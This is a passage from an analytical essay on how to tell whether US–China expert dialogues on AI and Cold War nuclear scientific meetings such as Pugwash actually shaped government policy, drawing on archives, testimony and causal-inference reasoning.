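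A government can influence a dialogue if its officials persuade participants, whose views then shape the experts' consensus. Selection can produce a similar result without anyone at the meeting changing their mind. What a government or an organiser already thinks affects who is invited, and who is invited affects the consensus.

| Pattern | What researchers would expect to find if it were the whole explanation |
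|---|---|
| The dialogue moves the government | Officials in contact with participants change their position on the subjects discussed, while officials without that contact do not |
| A common cause moves both | Experts and governments with no link to the dialogue change at about the same time and in the same direction |
| The government moves the dialogue | The idea is in internal government papers before it reaches the meeting, and the experts' position changes after contact with officials |
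| Selection | Participants held the view before they joined, and experts known to disagree received no invitation or permission to attend |

A common cause can produce a strong correlation between what experts and governments write about. Suppose that experts and a ministry, without any contact, each choose which of 100 AI risks to write about. Newspapers have reported accidents involving 20 of them. The experts write about 80% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80, while the ministry writes about 60% and 5% of the same groups. The experts therefore write about 24 risks, and the ministry also writes about 10 of these, or 42%. Of the 76 risks the experts left out, the ministry writes about 6, or 8%. A risk on the experts' list is about five times as likely to appear in an official text as one that isn't, although the experts had no effect on the ministry.

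The gap disappears when researchers compare similar risks. Among the 20 risks with a reported accident, the ministry writes about 60% of those the experts wrote about and 60% of those they did not. But researchers can make this correction only for causes they know about, and they can also overcorrect. If a dialogue led scientists to publish an open letter, and the letter persuaded the ministry, then treating the letter as an outside event would hide the dialogue's influence.

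A case can also combine patterns. For example, a government might send participants who share its views and still adopt a proposal that came from the dialogue.

### The events of 2022 and 2023, and later shocks

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months many people who had never thought about AI were using it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. The first IDAIS meeting took place that October, and governments issued the Bletchley declaration on 1 November.

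These dates suggest that the dialogues and governments were responding to the same causes. Governments would have had ample reason to discuss extreme risks at Bletchley even if the scientists had never met at Ditchley Park. The dates also suggest that the first IDAIS meeting drew people who already agreed, because three of its four conveners had publicly endorsed the extinction warning five months earlier. Their agreement at the meeting is therefore weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

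However, scientists helped to write and publicise the warnings, so they were partly responsible for this common cause. Haas noted that an epistemic community can create the shock that makes leaders seek advice, as when a scientific finding reaches the news. If the 2023 statements alarmed officials, Bengio and Russell may deserve some credit for the official texts that followed, but IDAIS deserves none for that effect. It is easy to credit IDAIS by mistake because the same people were involved in both the statements and the dialogues.

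A common cause better explains why two groups take up a subject than why they reach the same conclusion about it. In Dunlop's own case studies, American and European experts interpreted the same evidence on growth hormones in farm animals differently, and governments used these differing views to justify different policies. American and Chinese responses to AI have also differed. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies pushed in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and that the proposal was unpopular in China. It also reports that American officials tended to worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while Chinese officials tended to worry about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. Anyone who attributes a phrase used by both governments to a shock they both experienced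 therefore also has to explain why they drew the same lesson from it.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for three years when ChatGPT appeared, so the shocks of 2022 and 2023 cannot explain why it began. If the dialogue and government policy had common causes, these were earlier AI successes such as AlphaGo.

Later events could again have influenced both the scientists and governments. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool in an espionage campaign, and the following April the IDAIS scientists met in London to discuss AI-enabled attacks. Officials writing on the same subject could have drawn on the scientists' statement, Anthropic's report or their own government's intelligence. By one account, progress in AI also changed the dialogue itself. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in Track II talks on military AI, told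 NPR that the Chinese participants had become more willing to talk as the technology advanced and the risks became clearer.

### Comparing American and Chinese views

Two studies have compared what American and Chinese experts and institutions think about AI risks. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials, leading academics and people at AI companies. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" as they found them. For the United States, they used a similar method, focusing on policymakers and on testimony to government bodies.

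Experts in both China and the United States worried about AI systems that improve themselves explosively or escape human control. Scientists at Peking University warned that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese technical standard told companies to be cautious with models able to deceive people or copy themselves. In the United States, Bengio and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a Senate committee about loss of control and other catastrophic failures. The two countries' concerns also differed, with Chinese standards covering content that violates "core Socialist values" and China's government stressing equal access to AI.

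Wasil and Durgin were likely to find agreement because they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They said they were not trying to describe the debate over whether those risks were plausible. Their collection shows that both countries have worried experts, but not how common those experts are or whether their numbers are growing. Some of the statements also suggest that concern had sources other than dialogues. Bingxing Fang, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, wrote in 2020, three years before the first IDAIS meeting, about AI systems that might harm people to protect their own survival. When Representative Don Beyer said that Congress must not ignore existential risk, he cited the worries of Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, whose warnings were already public.

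Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, were more systematic. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, mostly from governments and companies. They read these line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by risk or policy approach. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports to focus on what each country was telling its domestic audience. Two researchers then separately judged whether the overlap on each subject was strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

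| Overlap | Risks | Policy approaches (selected) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; watermarking; licensing |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability; risk assessments; information disclosure |

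If IDAIS had been the main source of agreement, the overlap should have been strongest on the subjects it focused on, such as AI systems that copy themselves or evade control. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about these in China but much more discussion of them in the United States. The overlap was strongest on more ordinary subjects. Part of it was also older than IDAIS, since Chinese rules from 2021 already required transparency about recommendation algorithms. This is only mild evidence against IDAIS being the main source, because it had met just twice when the researchers collected the documents.

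The American side of the comparison also depended heavily on one administration. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order after the next election, which removed an important part of the overlap.

Neither study measured convergence, which researchers can establish only by comparing two countries at two or more dates to see whether they have become more alike. Even then, they would not know what had caused the change. Siddiqui and colleagues did find one real link between the countries, a white paper by the Chinese company Tencent that cited American evaluations of AI models. Its writers could have learned of those evaluations from published reports without attending any dialogue.

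Saad Siddiqui, the study's first author, works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and the study was meant to find promising subjects for future talks. Planning a dialogue this way is sensible, but it makes the dialogue's influence harder to detect. If organisers choose subjects on which official documents already overlap, the experts' later agreement will match official policy partly because the organisers drew the subjects from that policy.

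### When officials float ideas through outsiders

Governments sometimes put ideas into a dialogue deliberately. Direct military talks between the United States and China stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that American officials "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which subjects. They then negotiated over these ideas through official channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart military dialogue at their summit in Woodside, California, in 2023.

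By Beran's account, the American government had the idea before the experts did, though an observer who saw only the unofficial discussions and the later agreement might have concluded that the experts gave it to the governments. This is one person's account, given years afterwards, and it concerns military talks in general, not AI. Beran is also about to lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues, and so has a reason to describe such dialogues as useful. But exaggerating their importance would more naturally mean crediting the experts with the idea, not the officials, so this part of the account is easier to believe.

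Whether carrying a government's idea counts as influence depends on which government's position researchers are trying to explain. The American position did not come from the dialogue, but the dialogue may have changed the Chinese one. It would have done so if Chinese participants reported home what Washington was willing to discuss and Beijing then agreed to something it would otherwise have refused. That would be counterfactual influence even if the dialogue contributed no new ideas. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told NPR that such talks can make policymakers more aware of the other side's limits and of how it makes decisions.

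The dialogue's influence depends on what would have happened without it. American diplomats could have made the same suggestions to Chinese diplomats directly, at a greater risk of formal refusal. If Beijing would have agreed a few months later anyway, the dialogue sped up the agreement. If the Chinese participants objected to the proposed level of the talks and the Americans changed it before negotiating, the dialogue also changed the agreement's content. Beran's remarks to NPR are consistent with both possibilities.

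Treating the experts' agreement as independent support for the policy would be a mistake in any of these cases. When American officials hear Chinese experts endorse a proposal, it may have come from the officials themselves. The same caution applies to human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States had declared as its policy before China joined it in Lima.

### Research designs that could separate the patterns

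Researchers could compare experts who attended a dialogue with similar experts who did not, both before and after the meeting. The estimated effect of attending is the change among those who went, minus the change among those who stayed away:

effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose that 20% of attendees and 20% of non-attendees publicly supported a rule on reporting AI accidents before the meeting, and that a year later 60% of attendees and 45% of non-attendees did. Attendance would account for 15 percentage points of the attendees' 40-point rise, and events that affected both groups would account for the other 25.

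This estimate is sound only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the meeting, which is doubtful when organisers pick people who are already open to persuasion. A better comparison group would be experts who accepted an invitation but fell ill or missed a flight. People who were refused visas are less useful, because a government may refuse those whose views it dislikes. When more qualified people apply than a meeting can hold, organisers could draw lots for the last places. They could also ask every candidate about their views before announcing who will attend, which would show whether the views of those chosen already differed from the rest.

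IDAIS publishes its statements, so experts who did not attend can also read them and change their minds. The comparison would then measure only the effect of attending. It would also show only that the dialogue influenced its participants. To find out whether an expert community influenced governments, Haas recommended comparing countries and organisations in which it was active with others in which it was not, and comparing the periods before and after its activity. For AI, researchers could compare agencies whose advisers attended with agencies that had the same responsibilities but no link to the dialogue, since a common cause should affect both.

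Organisers could also choose part of the agenda by lot. They might list ten subjects, draw five for discussion, and track which of the ten later appear in official texts. Neither the news nor a government's existing plans could then determine which of the ten the experts discussed. One meeting would prove little. If governments later took up three of the ten subjects, all three would be among the five discussed one time in twelve by luck alone. The organisers would need to repeat the exercise over several meetings, and to persuade busy scientists to accept that some of their favourite subjects might not be drawn.

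## Archives and memoirs: scientists and nuclear arms control

No one chose the participants in the Cold War's scientific meetings at random, so historians must trace the meetings' influence through documents and memories. They have far more of both than anyone yet has for AI. The best-documented case concerns the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

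The first Pugwash conference took place in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. The businessman Cyrus Eaton financed the meeting of 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons together. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a launch site for intercontinental missiles. The two governments reduced this to one site each in 1974, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

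In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) argues that scientists who met through Pugwash helped to turn the Soviet government against missile defences. The book draws on Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western activists and policymakers. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) call it the only in-depth study that places the Soviet Pugwash group in international politics. Much of the case for Pugwash's influence therefore depends on one scholar's reading of the evidence.

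### Why missile defences could make war more likely

American scientists objected to missile defences because they thought a determined opponent could defeat any system then in prospect. They also thought defences would be dangerous even if they didn't work, because neither government could be sure that the other's would fail, and each would prepare for the worst.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, 200 of them on submarines that a surprise attack cannot reach. Without defences, a country that strikes first must expect 200 missiles in return, which should be enough to deter it. Now suppose each country builds a defence of its cities that can stop 200 missiles. Whichever country strikes first can hope to destroy the other's 800 land-based missiles and intercept the rest, so in a crisis each has a reason to attack before the other does. Each can also restore its threat by sending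 another 200 missiles to sea, which gives the other a reason to build a bigger defence.

Strategists say the temptation to strike first harms crisis stability, and the cycle of arms building harms arms-race stability. The argument about crises was unfamiliar in Moscow, where in the early 1960s the military still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. A military that plans to strike first has little reason to worry that defences make striking first more attractive.

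### How Soviet scientists changed their minds

American scientists had worked out this argument at home before they took it to Pugwash, which fits Adler's picture of a community of experts that formed inside one country. There is no evidence that the two sides invented the argument together. If the conferences mattered, it was because they helped an existing argument reach the other side.

There is strong evidence that the American case influenced at least one important Soviet figure. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of it. He had further informal meetings with American scientists that year and was more sympathetic by the end of it. Two Americans who met him before and after the change thought these meetings had caused it. They had an obvious interest in believing so, and other sources differ about what he thought. But they were comparing the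 same man's views at two dates, which is better evidence than a general impression that a meeting went well.

The Soviet side gave a similar account. In 1983 a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project. Von Hippel, who chaired the federation at the time, reports in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) that the committee recalled American physicists playing key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive. This is better testimony than the American physicists' own, because people seldom gain much by saying that foreigners changed their colleagues' minds. However, the committee wanted American help and may have flattered the Americans to get it.

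The letter dates these conversations to the late 1960s. An earlier article, von Hippel (1989) in *Arms Control Physics*, dates them to 1964 and names two Soviet scientists who then helped persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Both dates could be right if different people changed their minds at different times. But historians know little about what most Soviet participants thought, so they can only guess how many changed their minds.

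The Soviet government does not seem to have planted the idea, although it chose who could attend, watched them there, and in the early years hoped to use the conferences to spread its own foreign policy. The government was developing missile defences, so Soviet scientists who were merely repeating official views should have supported them. At least two important participants were sceptical of the American argument at first, but some of the delegation later disagreed with the military about it.

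The contacts made through Pugwash probably changed some minds that would otherwise have stayed the same, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that minds changed. Soviet scientists could read American journals, and Evangelista found that some Soviet citizens who never attended a conference turned against missile defences through such reading and their own reflection. However, these people had unusually independent views of Soviet policy. American articles also discussed American interests, whereas an American at private meetings could explain why limits would make the Soviet Union safer and could answer objections over several years. The informal meetings where much of the persuasion happened also relied on friendships that had begun at Pugwash.

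### From the scientists to the Soviet leadership

An offshoot of Pugwash, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, brought together scientists from just the two countries. The physicist Richard Garwin, who went to Moscow with the group, recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired it and that it met at the headquarters of the Soviet Academy, among other places. Soviet government officials attended a meeting in December 1967, so an argument made there could have reached the government even if no Soviet scientist believed it.

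At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official spoke against it. Evangelista found that this public disagreement attracted the attention of Soviet political leaders. One Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent, who could have reported on the discussions directly to Soviet leaders.

A small group decided whether to negotiate and sign: the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the members of an arms control commission. Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional links to this group, as did the scientists' superiors, whom the leaders greatly respected. But there is very little direct evidence that any of these scientists used their access to argue against missile defences. In the closest recorded instance, the president of the Academy, who would have discussed arms control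 with Pugwash scientists, spoke in favour of deterrence at an important meeting about offensive weapons.

Because Soviet policy-making was secretive, this gap in the record is only weak evidence against the claim of influence. But the gap falls at the step in the argument that most needs evidence.

One document partly fills this gap. In *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, a presentation to physicists, Evangelista (2023) quoted a draft memorandum from Millionshchikov's papers, dated September 1972. Reporting to the Academy's leadership on 15 years of Pugwash, Millionshchikov wrote that several of its proposals had reached government level and "were used in working out international agreements and treaties". He named six such agreements, including the ABM Treaty.

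The memorandum is close to conclusive evidence, since a well-placed insider wrote it within months of the treaty and not for the public. But Millionshchikov had helped lead the movement, was describing its achievements to the institution that sponsored it, and would probably have claimed some success in any case. The length of his list is another reason for caution. It includes the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) notes that historians generally trace that agreement to the way President John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev rethought the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists did help with the technical side of monitoring a ban, so Millionshchikov may have counted every treaty to which Pugwash had contributed anything at all.

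Soviet officials also began to defend limits on missile defences in terms of strategic stability, both in public and in private talks with Americans. Evangelista took this as a sign that somebody had taught the leaders the argument. It shows that they knew the argument, but not that they believed it, since a government that wants a deal has good reason to use the other side's language.

### Other reasons to sign the treaty

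American officials also made the strategic argument to Soviet leaders, before and during the official negotiations. According to Wang, however, Doty led a small group of scientists who informally advised Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, while Kissinger was negotiating the treaty. In the early 1970s Doty led a second group, which included some of the same scientists and held informal talks with Soviet scientists. If Soviet leaders got the argument from Kissinger's negotiators, American scientists may still deserve some of the credit, but their meetings with Soviet scientists deserve less.

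Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms-control agreement because it would improve relations with Washington. That alone probably would not have persuaded them to give up missile defences if they had expected the defences to work and had seen no harm in them.

The most serious rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had stopped expecting the defences to work. Soviet projects had gone badly, and some internal assessments found the technology unviable. If the leaders had accepted those assessments by the time they settled their negotiating position, they gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty and did not need a theory of stability to persuade them. Evangelista argued that considerable optimism about the technology remained. If so, the leaders needed some other reason to give it up, and the scientists' warning is a good candidate. The surviving evidence does not clearly favour either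 view.

This limits how much credit the scientists can have. Suppose there is an even chance that the leaders had already given up on the technology, in which case they would have signed regardless of what the scientists said. The probability that the scientists' advocacy was necessary then cannot exceed 50%, however good the evidence for every other link. If there is also a 60% chance that the scientists, rather than American officials or anyone else, persuaded leaders who were still optimistic, that probability falls to 30%. These numbers are illustrative and may slightly understate Pugwash's influence. American scientists had also told their Soviet colleagues that the defences would not work, and some of the technical pessimism in Moscow may have begun in those conversations.

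According to the political scientist David Holloway, Soviet military thinking also changed during the 1960s, moving from plans to strike first in a crisis towards the ability to retaliate after an attack. Leaders who accepted the newer view would have more easily seen why defences were destabilising. Much of the impetus came from the military, so it is hard to credit Pugwash with the wider change, though its scientists may have passed on American ideas about deterrence.

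This evidence best fits the view that the scientists were a contributing cause. They gave leaders another reason to accept a policy that already appealed to them on other grounds, when the United States was offering to negotiate. Using sources nobody had systematically evaluated before, Kubbig (1998) similarly found that Pugwash was a significant forum for communication but had its limits.

### Gorbachev's advisers and "Star Wars"

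In a later case, historians can check participants' memories against documents. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to find ways of stopping Soviet missiles with advanced technologies, including weapons in space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Soviet leaders had to decide whether to build something similar.

Von Hippel describes what followed as a success for scientific advice. In 1983 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and expert on high-power lasers, led a critical review of Soviet proposals for laser defences. The next year Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Academy's Space Research Institute, and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin led a group that recommended an "asymmetric response". They argued that the Soviet Union should develop countermeasures, which would cost much less than a matching system and work better. Mikhail Gorbachev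 took power in March 1985. That September, after advice from Velikhov and Sagdeev, he told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy". Over the next two years, according to von Hippel, the Soviet Union phased out most of the missile-defence programmes Gorbachev had inherited.

Velikhov's access to Gorbachev is much better established than any similar access in the 1960s. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, recall that Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser afterwards. All three took part in the events of the 1980s and wrote this account 40 years later.

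The documents complicate their story. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, who kept copies of official documents and notes from the time. They show that on 15 July 1985, eight weeks before the *Time* interview, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large research and development programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and the other for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. By then, Gorbachev had been in power for four months, and the scientists had already made their criticisms.

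Podvig found that sceptical reports could not stop the defence industry from pressing for a programme to match SDI. Velikhov's official commission had concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But the internal reports also recommended further research, which may have helped the industry make its case. The July decision committed the government only to building a technical base by 1995, and most of the projects predated SDI, so von Hippel was largely right to say that Gorbachev had inherited them. The memoir omits that Gorbachev's government first boosted them, against the scientists' advice.

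The reversal came later, and Podvig dated it using the history of Skif, a project to put an anti-satellite laser into orbit. In 1985 the government ordered the industry to bring forward Skif's first flight. In October 1986 Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik but failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons because Reagan would not limit SDI. Soviet leaders then seem to have considered more carefully how their own space weapons affected their negotiating position. In February 1987 a state commission cancelled the parts of Skif's test flight that might look like weapons tests. The flight failed in May, and by September all work on the new spacecraft had stopped.

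Work on countermeasures advanced over the same period. On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked the defence ministry and the defence industry to speed it up. Officials presented detailed plans the following July, and the government approved them soon afterwards. It had therefore adopted roughly what Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group had recommended about three years earlier.

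The match is weak evidence that the recommendation caused the policy, because countermeasures were already a well-known idea, some of the projects dated from 1984 or earlier, and the military had done its own studies of SDI. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders who disliked the arms race had no workable alternative to the industry's plans until technical assessments gave them confidence that they could defeat an American system cheaply and official talks with the United States became productive enough to compete with a military build-up. Scientists contributed to the technical assessments but did not create the political opening, and before it came their advice had little effect on what the government built.

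A similar problem arises with Gorbachev's decision to drop limits on SDI as a condition for cutting offensive missiles. Jeremy Stone, the director of the FAS, had argued in Moscow in April 1985 that the cuts themselves would remove American political support for the programme. Evangelista presented this as an example of scientists thinking about the other country's domestic politics. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's main advisers, recommended separating the two issues. Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, was publicly making much the same case. The US Congress had meanwhile restricted SDI to research and development, which made it look less threatening. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles. Gorbachev had several reasons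 to separate the issues, so he might have made much the same decision without any one adviser.

It is easier to credit the scientists when they did something themselves. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Velikhov signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations that could detect Soviet nuclear tests. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. Many Politburo members disliked the idea, and Gorbachev wondered aloud whether to go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied "Sorry boss" and said the Americans "are already here!" The quotation depends on Velikhov's memory, but the evidence that the stations were set up does not. It is very hard to imagine the Soviet government admitting American monitors that summer if the scientists had not arranged it.

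### Learning and adaptation in China

A government can accept what foreign experts recommend without accepting their reasons. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston named this distinction in the title of his 1996 article on Chinese arms-control policy in the 1980s and 1990s, "Learning versus adaptation". Officials learn, in this sense, when they change their beliefs about how the world works, for example by concluding that new weapons could make their own country less safe. They adapt when they keep their old beliefs and goals but change their behaviour because circumstances have changed. A government could sign a treaty in either case, so the signature alone doesn't show whether its officials changed their beliefs.

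To distinguish learning from adaptation, researchers can compare how officials behave before and after signing an agreement. Officials who have learned are likely to use the new argument among themselves and keep to it when foreign pressure eases. Those who are adapting are likely to change position when pressure is high, concede as little as they can, and reverse course when it suits them.

Chinese scientists had the opportunity to learn from their American counterparts. In May 1988 the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who had advised his government on arms control, went to Beijing to start a dialogue like the one American scientists already had with Soviet scientists. He found the list of Chinese participants "somewhat frightening" because it included people who worked directly on nuclear weapons. Wang, who tells the story from Panofsky's diary, suggests that the dialogue may have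 helped convince the Chinese authorities to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

The test ban offers the better evidence, because it put a real limit on China's own weapons. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, a 2000 article by Gill and Medeiros, lists Johnston's study among the few on how China made such decisions. It describes heavy pressure on China to stop testing. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese nuclear test in May 1995, and protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in Central Asia. France stopped testing in January 1996, leaving China as the only country still doing so. When China announced its own moratorium that July, its government said it was responding in part to the appeals of countries without nuclear weapons.

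This looks more like adaptation than learning. Gill and Medeiros report that China's military and scientific community had deep reservations about the treaty, which would be surprising if meetings with Americans had persuaded most of the weapons scientists. China's record on military openness was similar. It published its first white paper on arms control in November 1995, three months after a regional security forum had encouraged its members to issue such papers. But the paper contained little new information, and China later stopped reporting its arms trade to the United Nations to protest an American entry about Taiwan.

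Some people in Beijing argued for the nuclear test ban during a divisive internal debate. In 1997 China's foreign ministry set up an arms control department, which gave such people a permanent place in government. Officials who adapt policy for the sake of the country's image may also create jobs for experts who believe in arms control, and those experts' views could matter more later.

Later research gives little sign that Chinese strategists adopted American arms-control theory. Researchers who mapped about a decade of Chinese expert opinion wrote in War on the Rocks that most strategists still saw arms control in terms of power politics, and that many did not accept the United States' stated reasons for wanting it. Wu (2025) argues in *Keeping Pace with the Times* that China developed its own arms-control tradition, which values secrecy and puts military development ahead of reassurance.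 Ideas suited to two roughly equal superpowers did not fit China's position as the weaker party in its nuclear relationship with the United States. These findings concern the Chinese strategic community as a whole, and the few scientists who met Panofsky's group may have thought differently.

### Nuclear and AI sources compared

Most of what historians know about the Soviet decisions became available long after the events. Evangelista's book appeared 27 years after the ABM Treaty, and Podvig's 2017 article appeared 32 years after the July 1985 decision. At the same pace, comparable research on Biden and Xi's 2024 Lima statement would appear between 2051 and 2056.

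| Evidence | Nuclear cases | AI dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Government papers | Some open, including Soviet documents that the Soviet state would never have released | Internal files on AI policy still closed |
| What experts told each other | Mostly private, with later accounts from both countries | IDAIS publishes statements, but its discussions and the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings are private |
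| Participants' testimony | Memoirs and interviews, many from people who had left office or whose state no longer existed | Webinars, podcasts and interviews by people still involved in the talks |
| Other contact between the countries' experts | Almost none when Pugwash began | Universities, companies, journals and international conferences |

Soviet and American scientists had few contacts outside their dialogues, which helped historians trace influence as much as the archives did. When Soviet physicists began to repeat an American argument in the 1960s, they could have learned it in only a few places. Evangelista points out that Chinese and American experts now have so many ties that meetings between their arms-control scientists are not so "special". The same applies to AI, where a Chinese researcher can read an American idea online as easily as hear it at a dialogue.

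Evangelista also cautions against assuming that Chinese scientists have the standing with their leaders that Soviet scientists had. Soviet scientists had privileged access because leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. It is an open question whether Chinese scientists have such access, and whether Chinese leaders would follow their recommendations if the security establishment objected.

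The AI record is better than the Pugwash record in one way, because IDAIS has published its statements, while historians of Pugwash often have to reconstruct what a scientist proposed and when. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Kraft and colleagues add that many relevant government sources remain classified.

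The archives that did open were also disappointing. In 1994, while working on the book, Evangelista told an interviewer that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). Two of the most useful sources, Millionshchikov's memorandum and Kataev's copies, survive in the papers of individuals. Historians still do not know whether any scientist told Brezhnev or Kosygin that missile defences were dangerous, or whether either man would have needed to be told.

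## Testimony and records: the 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons

The American and Chinese files on the Lima summit are still closed, so the only evidence of why Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons there comes from public documents and people who took part in official or unofficial talks. Even so, the agreement is the best case for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue having influenced policy, because several people have credited Track II talks with it and Brookings had published the same principle seven months earlier.

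### What Biden and Xi affirmed

The two presidents met on 16 November 2024, and each government published its own account. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, just before one on the need for prudence in developing military AI, but it does not mention AI itself.

The English version of the first Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same clause but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The account omits the sentence on military AI and a general commitment to address the risks of AI systems. Both appear in a fuller account by a ministry spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), time-stamped about three and a half hours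 later.

The matching clause suggests that diplomats had settled the wording beforehand. Chinese officials may have made the omissions to shorten a long document, or because they were less willing to publicize a commitment on military AI in general. But China confirmed the nuclear clause twice in one morning, so the Americans were not exaggerating what Xi had accepted.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters after the meeting that the two countries had never made this statement before (Sullivan, 2024, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*). He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, and described the principle as a place to start.

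### Who has claimed credit

Kahl made his claim on 10 January 2025, in the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States*. He said that the Track II discussions had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that the group was "proud to say" that the two presidents had endorsed it. Strictly, he said only that the endorsement followed the discussions, which would be true even if nobody in either government had heard of the dialogue. Kahl was also the Pentagon's top policy official in 2022, when the department wrote a similar commitment into its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy. He could have brought the idea from the government to the dialogue.

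*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary on the Brookings website, makes the stronger claim that five years of the dialogue laid the "groundwork" for the presidents' decision. The rest covers three Cold War crises in which human judgment may have prevented a nuclear war, and whether an AI system would have shown the same restraint. The commentary contains no evidence of how China reached its decision, and Brookings is one of the dialogue's two hosts.

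Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, made the strongest claim. He told NPR in September 2026 that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level", which means it would not have happened without Track II talks. Shanahan took part in such talks, so he knows what some of the participants told each other. But NPR does not report that he had any role in the official negotiations, or how he knows that China would otherwise have refused.

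Shanahan credited Track II in general rather than the Brookings–Tsinghua group specifically, and there were other unofficial contacts. In April 2022, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an article whose author reported speaking several times over the previous six months with retired Chinese military leaders about the risks of AI (CNAS 2022). If several channels carried the same message to Beijing, unofficial talks as a whole could have been necessary even though no single dialogue was.

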